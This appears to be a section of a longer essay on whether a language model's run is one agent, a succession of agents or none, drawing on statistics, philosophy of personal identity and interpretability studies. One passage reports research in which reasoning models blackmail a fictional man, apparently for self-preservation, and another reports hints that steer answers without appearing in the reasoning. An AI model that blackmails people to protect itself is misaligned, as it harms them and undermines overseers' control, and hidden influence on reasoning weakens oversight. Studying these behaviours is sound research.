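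The mathematician George Pólya studied an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The probability of red is 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 after one red and 3/4 after two. Early draws affect the share of red much more than late ones, because the thousandth added ball joins about a thousand others. In the long run, the share settles at a level that differs from urn to urn, and every level between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

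The urn seems to fit the chain view perfectly, since each draw changes the urn that produces the next one, but tossing an unchanging coin can give the same statistics. Someone picks a number $p$ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and repeatedly tosses a coin that lands red with probability $p$ and blue otherwise. The probability of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for the urn. For the coin, it is the average of $p^2$, which is also 1/3. Red followed by blue has probability 1/6 in both cases, and the probabilities of all longer sequences match too. An observer who saw only the colours therefore could not tell which procedure produced them.

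Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, proved that this is no accident. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability depends only on how many times each result occurs, and not on the order. The investor's choices have this property: safe then risky has probability 0.125, and so does risky then safe. De Finetti's theorem states that for any infinite exchangeable sequence of two-way choices, there is a distribution $\mu$ such that

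$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,d\mu(p)$$

where $s$ is the number of safe choices among the first $n$. In other words, the sequence behaves as though someone had drawn a bias $p$ once, from $\mu$, and then left it alone. For Pólya's urn, $\mu$ is uniform. For the investor, half of it sits at 0.9 and half at 0.2.

The translation also works in the other direction. Remove both investors and put in a single chooser who keeps a running score, starting at zero. Every safe choice adds 1.50 to the score and every risky one subtracts 2.08. The probability that the next choice is safe is

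$$0.2 + \frac{0.7}{1 + e^{-\text{score}}}$$

This chooser's probability of making a safe choice starts at 0.55, rises to 0.77 after a safe choice or falls to 0.28 after a risky one, and matches every other probability in the table. Its character changes with each choice, yet even a million ordinary runs wouldn't be enough to distinguish it from two investors who never change.

The equivalence holds only under certain conditions, some of which can be tested. When a fixed bias produces the choices, an early safe choice can only raise the probability of a later one or leave it unchanged, so a fixed bias could not explain a model that became less likely to choose the safe fund after choosing it once. Order matters in most real text, as it does for a coding agent that considers Go only after writing 600 lines of Python, so the theorem applies best to repeated choices of the same kind. For finite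 sequences, it may hold only approximately.

Even with exchangeable data, the mixture formula is at best an approximation for real models. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the martingale property, which requires a prediction to stay the same on average as more data come in. The investor's predictions satisfy it, because 0.77 and 0.28 average out to 0.55. They found violations in language models across three experiments and concluded that the models do not learn from examples in their prompts by Bayesian updating. This counts against the random-draw view more than the chain view, which doesn't require the changes to average out.

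A defender of this view could propose more complicated characters, such as an investor who gets bored and switches funds. But if the characters can be arbitrarily complicated, the view is true of every run of every model. The sampler could generate all its pseudo-random numbers before a run begins, and each list of numbers would define a character who was always going to write the text that list produces. Drawing the list would then count as drawing a character. The view is informative only if its characters are much simpler than the runs they explain, as when one fact about an investor's taste for risk predicts dozens of later choices.

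### A choice made by a coin

Ordinary records can't distinguish the two views, but interventions can. Suppose a coin flip decides the investor's first choice and picks the safe option. If the run began with one of the two investors and kept the same one throughout, the flip is no evidence of which one it was, and the next choice should be safe with probability 0.55. If making a choice changes the investor, and a forced choice does so as much as a free one, the probability should be 0.77.

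Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain what goes wrong when a model treats the coin's choice like any other. Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that leave out what the expert knew, and in these recordings every opened box contains a prize.

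When the expert opens a box, such as box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize. When the model has to act, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that this box holds the prize, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. A restaurant chatbot makes the same mistake when it invents cheeseburgers for the menu and then treats its own sentence as evidence of what the kitchen serves.

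In the recordings, the location of the prize caused the expert's choice, so the choice was evidence of the location. The model's random pick has no such cause. Ortega and colleagues therefore argue that an agent should treat its own actions as interventions, which statisticians write with a "do" operator. For a hidden fact $\theta$ and an action $a$, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta) \qquad\qquad P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta)$$

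An intervention leaves out the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, so the agent can learn from what happens after it acts but not from having acted.

In the investor example, the hidden fact is whether the investor is cautious. If a coin flip selects the safe option, the first formula raises the weight on the cautious investor to 0.82, while the second leaves it at 0.50. The correct probability that the next choice is also safe is 0.55, but a model that conditions on the coin flip gives 0.77.

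If an experimenter prefills "safe", a language model has to treat the word as its own choice, because a prefilled word looks just like a sampled one. The result is more interesting when the text says that a coin decided the choice. Cautious and bold people obey a coin equally often, so a model with a good grasp of character should disregard the choice, and its probability of choosing "safe" next should stay at 0.55. If the probability rises to 0.77 anyway, either the model failed to take the coin into account or the choice itself changed the model, regardless of how it was made. Experiments that replace a model's answer with a different one are versions of this test.

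### How the error builds up

Ortega and colleagues simulated twenty rounds with five slot machines. One machine paid out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert in the training data picked the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best machine in the simulation was always machine 1, but the imitator didn't know which machine was best.

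When the imitator conditioned on its own past actions, two of the three runs shown went to the wrong machine. In one of them, it picked machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it was paid only five times. When the imitator treated its actions as interventions, it tried more machines at first, and all three runs ended up mostly on machine 1. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern. When an imitator that conditions on its own actions picks machine 3, its odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any one other machine, rise sixfold (0.6 divided by 0.1). Getting no payout divides those odds by three (0.75 divided by 0.25), so they still double every time it plays machine 3 and loses.

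The problem arises only if there is a hidden common cause, something the model can't see that both influenced the expert's actions and affects what comes next. If a label on the box shows where the prize is, for example, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The error also becomes negligible when later observations are informative enough. A coding agent that assumes a library has a certain function will soon find out whether it does by running the code, but an agent that speculates for ten pages about a user's motives without asking the user anything gets no new evidence to correct it.

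The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is demanding because it requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and can respond to whatever situation the agent gets itself into. During training, the agent takes its own action, and the expert then reveals what the right action would have been in that situation. The agent's score depends on how much probability it gave to the expert's action, and the training never treats the agent's own action as an example to learn from.

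A collection of recordings can't replace the expert. Once the agent departs from a recording, the rest of it no longer applies, and another recording that starts with the agent's action may come from an expert who knew something different. Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem in 2021. A language model in pretraining is in the same situation, because it learns from text whose writers knew things they didn't write down. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers may help, since it rewards actions for their results, but it doesn't supply the expert's corrections at each step.

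For language, the model would also have to distinguish the tokens it wrote from those the user wrote, because the same word is evidence in one case and an intervention in the other. With three tokens that can each take two values and come from either writer, there would be 64 possible histories instead of eight. Chat formats mark whose turn it is, which gives a model some of the information it needs, but the marking is wrong whenever someone prefills part of the model's turn.

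All of this assumes that the hidden fact came before the action. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the action came first and determined where the prize was, the model would be right to predict a prize in the box it had opened. A model that writes that its character is a vegetarian may be in the same position. If nothing in the prompt or the earlier text had settled the character's diet, the sentence establishes that diet rather than giving evidence of an existing one. Similarly, moving from 0.55 to 0.77 is a delusion if the investor's character was already fixed, but not if the first choice helped to create it. In the second case, the choice has changed the agent, as the chain view holds.

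## The views that a run is a succession of agents, or no agent

Economists and philosophers described people as successions of agents long before language models existed. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considered a person who plans their spending for the years ahead and can reconsider at any time. The person will usually abandon the plan even if everything turns out as expected, because people give less weight to pleasures that are further away, and the distances change as time passes.

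Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. They can have a reward worth 100 on day 10 or one worth 150 on day 12. On day 0, the smaller reward is worth 100/11, or about 9.1, to them, and the larger one is worth 150/13, or about 11.5, so they plan to wait. On day 10, the smaller reward is worth 100 and the larger one only 150/3 = 50, so they take the smaller one. Strotz proved that a plan is sure to survive reconsideration only if each extra day multiplies the weight by the same factor $k$, so that a reward $t$ days away has the weight

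$$\lambda(t) = k^t$$

If $k$ is 0.9, the larger reward is worth 21.5% more than the smaller one, whether the person decides on day 0 or day 10.

Strotz writes that someone who does not discount the future at a constant rate becomes "a different person with a new discount function" as time passes, and that a life contains "an infinity of individuals". Such a person can try to bind their later selves, or can settle for the best plan that those selves will carry out. Strotz bound his own later selves by having his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, which meant giving up interest he could have used.

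### Later selves

Strotz's selves differ only in how far they are from each reward. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, also allowed for changes in character and ideals. He compared the survival of a person to that of a nation. After the Norman Conquest, some English institutions continued and others didn't, and once a historian knows which, there is no further fact to discover about whether the nation survived. Parfit thought a person's identity over time likewise consists of links such as memories, intentions and lasting traits. He called the direct links connectedness, which comes in degrees. He called an overlapping chain of these links continuity.

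In one of Parfit's examples, a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist expects to inherit vast estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her. If he changes his mind, she may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that her middle-aged husband can't release her from it.

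In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that what someone ought to believe depends only on their present mental state, and that their own past beliefs have no more authority over them than another person's. One objection is that a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics four times a day seems irrational, while a hall full of physicists who disagree does not. Hedden answers that the physicists in the hall have different evidence. The fickle physicist has the same evidence all day, and four people with that evidence would be just as wrong to disagree. People who respond properly to their evidence at each moment will have fairly stable beliefs as a by-product.

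This account suits a language model unusually well, because the model's only record of its earlier steps is the text so far. In one of Hedden's thought experiments, a teleporter destroys a woman in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Hedden argues that we can work out what each copy should believe without deciding which, if either, is the original woman. Researchers routinely do much the same to a run when they copy a half-finished text and let the model continue it twice.

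If Hedden is right, a model that reverses an early choice isn't irrational merely for doing so. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, draws on Hedden's idea to doubt that rationality requires consistent choices over time.

### What holds the selves together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) includes an example from John Broome that shows what can go wrong without some tie between selves. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better and they aren't equally good either. Abraham can then reasonably set out for the mountain. At the foot of the mountain, he can just as reasonably turn back, but by then he has damaged Isaac's trust for nothing and would have done better to stay at home.

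Michael Bratman answers that humans are planning creatures. Once someone has adopted a plan, they are under rational pressure to stick to it as long as nothing is wrong with it. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he counts these plans, and more general policies, among the things that organise human activity over time. The pressure would presumably apply even if Abraham had chosen by tossing a coin. A coding agent that happened to sample Python could therefore have a reason to continue in Python even if switching to Go took no effort and it had no preference between the two languages.

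Edward McClennen and David Gauthier go further. They think a rational person sometimes carries out a plan even when another action would now serve them better, which McClennen calls resolute choice. Their test case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon drinking gains nothing, and someone who foresees this will struggle to form the intention. McClennen and Gauthier conclude that drinking is rational, since people who reason that way get the million, though others find that conclusion absurd.

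According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the plan must be defensible both when the person makes it and when they carry it out. So resolute choice can unite selves who share most of their values, but the middle-aged Russian may see no reason to give his land away.

Plans also pose a problem for Hedden's claim that rationality concerns only single moments. Podgorski (2016) argues that some rational norms govern processes that take time, and *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) proposes one such norm, that of filling in the details of a partial plan. An agent that decides to write a tool in Python but never chooses what the tool will do has made a mistake, though it may be hard to say at which moment.

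People may also stick to an early choice because it has changed how they see themselves. *Cached Selves*, an essay by Salamon and Rayhawk for the forum LessWrong, collects social psychology experiments on this effect. In one, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had volunteers ask homeowners to put a big, ugly "Drive Safely" sign in their yard, and 19% agreed. Among homeowners who had accepted a three-inch version two weeks earlier, 76% agreed. Nearly half agreed after signing a petition to "keep America beautiful", which had nothing to do with driving.

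Salamon and Rayhawk explain this by suggesting that the brain builds a self-image from what it remembers saying and doing, even if a lie, a salesperson or chance was responsible. They also describe a 1959 study in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to say that a boring experiment had been interesting. Those who got $20 still thought it boring, but those who got $1 tended to say later that it had been interesting. Perhaps they took their own words as evidence of what they had felt all along, or perhaps they changed their opinion to avoid thinking of themselves as people who lie for a dollar. As with Pólya's urn, a fixed taste and a changing one can produce the same behaviour. The essay now has a 2021 note warning that most studies of priming, a related effect, seem to have failed to replicate, and that readers shouldn't adopt its advice based on the research it describes.

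### The chooser in a run

The weights stay the same as a run's text grows, much as the discount function in Strotz's model keeps its shape as the present moves forward in time. If the agent is the weights, a run has a single agent, which is also the agent in every other run of the model. On the chain view, the agent is the disposition that the weights and the text produce together. The text includes the earlier draws, so the next agent depends partly on which option the last one happened to pick, whereas Strotz's selves change simply because time passes.

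Researchers can measure how much one draw matters by returning to that point in the text and drawing again.

### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for forking tokens in the output of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then. A forking token is a single token whose replacement by a likely alternative leads the rest of the run to a different outcome. They first had the model write an answer by taking the most probable token at every step. At each position, they then substituted each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and sampled 30 completions from each. A second model, Gemini Flash, extracted the final answers. The procedure used about a million tokens per original answer, so they covered only about 30 questions in each of seven tasks.

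They used a statistical model to find where in the original text the distribution of final answers changed abruptly. They also estimated the chance that a run would reach the end of that text without sampling an alternative that shifted the distribution past a set threshold. With only two possible answers, that threshold is a shift of about 42 percentage points.

| Task | Answers with an abrupt change | Average chance of avoiding a large shift |
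|---|---|---|
| Following a coin through several flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 30% |
| Multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | 33% |
| Open-ended maths problems | 27% | 18% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 13% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 26% |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 27% |

The last column is low partly because small risks add up. If each of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of causing a fork, a run has only a 37% chance of avoiding forks entirely. The estimates may also exaggerate the problem. Bigelow and colleagues' formula weights each completion by its probability, but probable completions already turn up more often in a random sample. This counts their probability twice and can let a few of the 30 completions dominate the result.

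Some individual forks still had a large effect on the answer. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the 34th token, where the model began to write "Mia Sara", an actress born on that day in 1967. From then on, it almost always gave the wrong answer. In a maths problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 or $504 depending on whether the model opened a parenthesis after the words "weekly consumption". The correct answer, 21, had been the most likely one before the model started writing.

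These results show that a single draw can change what a model does afterwards, but they are weak evidence that it changes what the model prefers. Someone who misremembers a birthday may keep giving the wrong date while still wanting to give the right one. The story task was the closest to a free choice, and only 7% of its texts contained an abrupt change.

Bigelow and colleagues suspect that people and models handle slips differently. If someone telling a story means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel but accidentally says "hole", they will probably correct themselves, whereas a model might continue with a story about a hole. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is less clear for models with hidden reasoning. It is also less clear for people who make up a story as they go along.

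### Resampling whole sentences

Many alternative tokens change only the wording, so later researchers resampled entire sentences. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution, with an average length of 144 sentences. They generated 100 continuations from each sentence and another 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence in its place. Keeping only the replacements $T$ that differed in meaning from the original sentence $S$, they defined the importance of $S$ as

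$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big]$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they move apart.

Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step were more important than calculations or recalled facts. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, had made calculations look most important. The two methods give different results because a calculation may be necessary for the answer but follow almost inevitably from an earlier plan, so if researchers delete it, the model does it again. Plans therefore seem to organise a run much as Bratman thinks they organise a life. As with Abraham, though, keeping to a plan doesn't require a change in values.

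Maths problems reveal little about values. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a fictional scenario in which models often blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair, apparently to protect themselves. They took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled each sentence 100 times. Because models often restate a deleted idea a few lines later, Macar and colleagues kept deleting the idea until it stopped reappearing. They called the number of deletions the idea's resilience.

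Statements about self-preservation, such as the claim that the model's survival took precedence over ethics, stopped reappearing after about one to four deletions. Removing them had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed the man (a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements are more like after-the-fact justifications than causes of the decision.

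They also tested whether a planted sentence works as well as one the model samples. To discourage blackmail, they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other second thoughts. These were written by hand or taken from other models or from other runs of the same model. All three kinds had average effects near zero on the final decision. Sentences with the same meanings had much larger effects when the model itself had sampled them at that point, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail.

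A model has no record of who wrote a sentence, so the difference must lie in the text. A handwritten sentence often fits poorly with what comes before it, and the model ignores it or soon overrides it. In the blackmail runs, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences sampled on the spot. Experiments that replace a model's choice with something it would almost never have written may therefore underestimate the effect of a real choice.

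In another experiment, Macar and colleagues removed a hint from a model's prompt but kept text the model had written under its influence. They first gave the model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor thinks the answer is B, and picked 40 solutions that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then cut each solution off after each sentence in turn, added the text before the cut to the question without the hint, and let the model finish. The more text they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence.

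Some increase was inevitable, since any solution that ends in B must lead to B more reliably as it nears its end. The gradual rise still shows that many small steps can redirect a run without one obvious fork. It also weakens the conclusion about blackmail. If a hint can steer a model without appearing in its reasoning, a desire for self-preservation might too, and deleting the sentences that mention that desire wouldn't remove it.

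### When a change makes a new agent

The view that a run is a succession of agents needs a criterion for when one agent ends and another begins, and not every change in disposition can count. Someone who burns their tongue on a vindaloo and orders a korma the next time is still the same person, who has learned something about vindaloo and dislikes pain as much as before. If every change in disposition produced a new agent, a run would contain a new agent at every token, and calling it a succession of agents would only mean that the text keeps getting longer.

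A defender of the view could start by counting only changes in preference that new information and switching costs can't explain. These are the changes that the fixed-utility view rules out. But people come to like coffee or opera without becoming someone else, so the number of preferences that change must matter too.

Parfit later suggested a threshold in *What We Believe Ourselves To Be*, part of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He counts someone as strongly connected to themselves the day before if at least half the usual number of direct psychological links hold between the two days. To adapt this to a run, a researcher could copy the text before and after a sampled choice and ask both copies the same few hundred questions about preferences. Asking one copy twice would show how many differences are due to chance. If the answers before and after the choice agreed less than half as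 much as usual, it would be reasonable to speak of a new agent.

A single draw would probably almost never pass this test. Models ranked outcomes in much the same order across Trhlik and colleagues' writing tasks, so most preferences persist through changes much larger than one token. If a model's favorite animal changes from octopuses to crows, nothing suggests that its preferences about saving lives change too.

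Small changes could still add up. If a run kept 95% of its preferences over every thousand tokens, and lost ones never returned, only 36% of the original ones would be left after twenty thousand. Each stage would be strongly connected to the one before it, but the last would be only weakly connected to the first. Parfit's criterion of personal identity requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections, so by that standard there would still be one agent. But he also spoke of successive selves when direct connections become weak, and in that sense there would be more than one. Once we know how many preferences the stages share, these descriptions differ mostly in wording.

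Parfit's criterion also requires that the chain doesn't branch, and a run can branch whenever someone regenerates a reply. Two continuations of one text are equally continuous with it, but they can't both be the same agent as the earlier one unless they are the same agent as each other. A defender of the chain view can reasonably stop counting agents and ask only how strongly the stages of a run are connected.

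### Transition probabilities instead of agents

The no-agent view avoids these problems by not looking for an agent. Nottingham proposes treating a model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with certain probabilities. In a given state, the model's token probabilities are the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. One state may lead to X and another to Y, and no single set of goals has to explain both.

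Everything depends on what counts as a state. In a Markov chain, the next state $s_{n+1}$ depends only on the current one:

$$P(s_{n+1} \mid s_n, s_{n-1}, \dots, s_1) = P(s_{n+1} \mid s_n)$$

This is exactly true of a language model if the state is the whole text so far and the text fits in the model's context. But it is nearly useless, for the same reason that utility functions over whole histories are uninformative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4{,}699}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and a run never returns to an earlier text because the text only gets longer.

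A practical model needs broader states, such as "writing code" and "running tests", and with these the equation can be false. For example, an agent that chose Python 600 lines ago will keep writing Python, so "writing code" is too broad, and the state has to include the language. If the state must also include the agent's current plan and goal, the Markov chain starts to look like a description of an agent.

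Nottingham's practical advice holds up better, because it is sensible whether or not the system is an agent. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls a system practically aligned if it doesn't misbehave on any input it will actually receive, as opposed to any physically possible input. Nottingham thinks the easiest way to come close to guaranteeing this is to start with a tightly restricted set of inputs and expand it very gradually.

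A reader of Nottingham's post agreed that models don't act to maximise a reward, but thought this was because they were trained on miscellaneous text and snippets of people acting, never on a rational agent's complete sequence of actions. The reader considered the randomness and the number of states irrelevant. If so, the no-agent view depends on how models are trained, and it should become less accurate as developers train them to complete long tasks.

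The biggest difficulty for the no-agent view is that predictions based on goals often work. Anyone who asks a coding agent to fix a failing test can predict, without knowing any token probabilities, that it will read the test, edit the code and run the test again. The utilities that Zhou and Ackerman fitted to models' choices also predicted most new choices.

A defender of the no-agent view can reply that goals are a convenient summary of the probabilities, much as temperature is a summary of how molecules move. People with goals wrote most of the training text, and reinforcement learning rewarded success, so it isn't surprising that the outputs look purposeful, and this may well explain why the predictions work. But physicists still find temperature informative, and a short list of utilities that predicts thousands of new choices is informative too. The no-agent view is more convincing where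 the summary fails, as when the same models worked no harder for outcomes they ranked highly.

### What each view predicts

Suppose a model has to name a small program, has no preference between "Finch" and "Wren", and samples "Finch". It then makes other minor design choices. Later, when changing the name would still take no extra work, a researcher asks which name it prefers. If the researcher first deleted the choice and everything after it, all four views would predict even odds, because no trace of the choice would remain.

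The table shows three more informative edits. The no-agent view alone implies no prediction, so its row shows what would happen under the simplest mechanism, in which a name becomes more likely just because it is already in the text. The predictions of the random-draw and chain views differ very little for these edits, and telling the model that a coin made the choice would distinguish them better.

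| View | Choice erased, but later text kept | Choice replaced with "Wren" | Choice of "Finch" attributed to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-utility | Even odds | Even odds, or a lean towards Wren for consistency | Even odds, unless the other model seems well informed |
| Random-draw | A lean towards Finch if the later text suggests a character who would like it | A lean towards Wren | Even odds, since another model's taste says little about this character |
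| Chain | A lean towards Finch if it influenced the later choices | A lean towards Wren if the model treats the choice as its own | A weaker lean towards Finch, or none |
| No-agent | Even odds if the later text doesn't contain the name | A lean towards Wren | The same lean towards Finch as if the model had chosen it |

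## Is the choice made before it is sampled?

The Finch and Wren example assumed that the model had no preference until it sampled a name. If the model had already settled on Finch internally, the draw would have revealed a choice instead of creating one, and the model's later preference for Finch would be unsurprising. The fixed-utility view would explain such a run well. The random-draw and chain views matter only if early draws decide something that the prompt left open. The no-agent view is compatible with either result.

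Many prompts lead to much the same outcome in nearly every run. But as the secret-number game showed, a model can't make different private decisions in separate runs of the same prompt before it writes anything, because every run starts from the same activations (the numbers the network computes from the text).

### Topics that are settled at the prompt

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) wrote eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with others asking for a sport, a chemical element, a philosopher or an invention. They sampled 50 completions of each prompt at temperature 1 from both a post-trained model and its base model, the version before post-training. On every prompt, the post-trained model named fewer different topics, and its most common topic took a larger share of the completions.

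Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as a change from simulating to enacting. A base model predicts text that others wrote, so it has to spread its probability over everything they might have said. A post-trained model produces text that becomes its own input, so it may benefit from having a plan. They conclude that the post-trained model commits to a topic before its first token. This description fits if one food appears in 49 of 50 completions. If two foods split the completions 30 to 20, the model would have narrowed the options to two, and sampling would have chosen between them.

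They also measured uncertainty about single tokens, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, a fair coin toss 0.69 and the roll of a fair die 1.79. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote its own chat answers, the median entropy of its next token was 0.02 nats. On ordinary web text without chat formatting, it was 1.74.

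Part of that gap comes from the different kinds of text. For a fairer comparison, Asvin G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models answer the same 20 questions and measured each model's entropy as it read all the answers. Every model was most certain when reading its own answers. Overall, they report that entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. The advantage was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama showed no such advantage.

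One cause seems to be surprise. A token's surprise, $S$, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Asvin G. and Lindsey added a single token to a text, chosen to be more or less likely, and found that the entropy of the next prediction changed roughly as follows:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

A token more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about what comes next. $\beta$ was close to zero outside a chat but strongly negative at the start of a chat answer, so there the model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Some of the narrowing therefore happens after the first token is sampled.

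Low entropy per token can also add up to a lot of randomness over a long answer. If each of 500 tokens had an entropy of 0.02 nats, the whole answer would have 10 nats, about as much as 14 coin tosses. Most of that could be in the wording, but a single token where two topics were almost equally likely could change what the answer is about.

### Going against the expected topic

If a post-trained model chooses a topic before it starts answering, prefilling a different topic should make it less certain about what comes next. To test this, Asvin G. and Lindsey took openings such as "Haggis is" from the model's own answers to specific requests, such as to describe haggis. They prefilled each opening after either that specific request or an open-ended one, such as to think of a food, and measured the entropy of the next few hundred tokens. In all eight domains, the post-trained model was less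 certain after the open-ended request. The base model was more certain after the open-ended request, perhaps because the opening identified which of many possible foods the text was about.

They also told Llama-3.1-70B that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer, and asked it to judge whether they had. In five domains, the model reliably detected short prefills, giving the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Asvin G. and Lindsey then replaced the stored activations at the user's tokens with those from the matching specific request. For example, the visible text still asked for any food, but the activations came from a request to describe haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

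The swap also worked in the other direction. When the model had freely chosen its topic, swapping in activations from a request for a different topic could make it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight domains for at least one timing of the swap. It worked even when the swap came after the model had finished its answer, so the model must compare the answer with the user's tokens when it gives its verdict. The part of the swap along the model's representations of surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict, which suggests that the verdict doesn't depend on the mechanism that raises entropy.

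The stored activations that Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret as the model's intention may simply contain the question. A mismatch between a request to describe haggis and an answer about pizza is good evidence of interference, whether or not the model ever intended to write about haggis. A better test would compare common and rare topics that the model had sampled itself. If the stored activations contain an intention to write about pizza, the model should identify a run that happens to sample sushi as prefilled, even though nobody interfered.

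Asvin G. and Lindsey acknowledge that their models were well behind the frontier, that their prompts were simple and that they ran some experiments only on Llama-3.1-70B. They didn't test agents, whose own text alternates with files and tool results. They also don't know how a model recognizes its own text. Like the experiments with planted sentences, their results are evidence that a prefilled choice isn't a perfect substitute for a sampled one.

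### Reading an answer before the reasoning

Other researchers have tried to read a model's answer from its activations before it writes any reasoning. They use a probe, a simple formula fitted to activations from many examples, and test it on new ones. They usually report its performance as AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

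In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small Gemma and Qwen models on yes/no questions. Their probes predicted the final answer from the activations at the last token before the reasoning. The table averages their results over the five models.

| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
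| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging whether sports sentences are plausible | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

The answer was easiest to read in advance on the two tasks where reasoning barely helped, as you would expect if the model already had an answer. On logic problems, the model seems to have worked out more of the answer as it wrote.

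When the researchers pushed the activations along the probe's direction, the answers flipped more often than after equally large pushes in unrelated directions. But they kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have come from biasing that one word. Early answers could also be changed. When the researchers replaced the models' reasoning on the anachronism questions with misleading reasoning, every model changed its correct answer more than half the time.

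Reasoning models show a similar pattern when they decide whether to use a tool. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to predict that decision before the first reasoning token, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models and both sets of tasks. The predictions got worse early in the reasoning and were nearly perfect by its end. The probe's first and last predictions agreed in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, the model may have changed its decision while reasoning, though some of the disagreements could be probe errors.

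Before the first token is sampled, all of these probes can distinguish between questions, but not between two runs of the same question. If a model answers "yes" in 60% of runs, no probe at that point can identify which runs those will be. A very high AUC therefore shows that few of the questions had a nearly even split between answers.

Answers can also settle partway through a text. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write a few lines of working before giving a verdict, and computed the log-odds of the two possible verdicts at every token. They counted a verdict as settled once its probability had reached 88% and the other verdict never again became more likely. When asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, the model gave its verdict around token 43, and the verdict had settled about 17 tokens earlier. When the model only had to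 say which of two sums was larger, the verdict settled after about six tokens, roughly 31 before it appeared. The model always took its most likely token, so these results show when an answer settles, but not whether sampling a different token could have changed it.

*Hidden Commitment* (2026) also finds a late signal. When two documents in a prompt contradicted each other, a probe predicted with an AUC of 0.994 which one a Qwen model would follow, but only as the model was forming its answer. The signal at the end of the prompt was much weaker.

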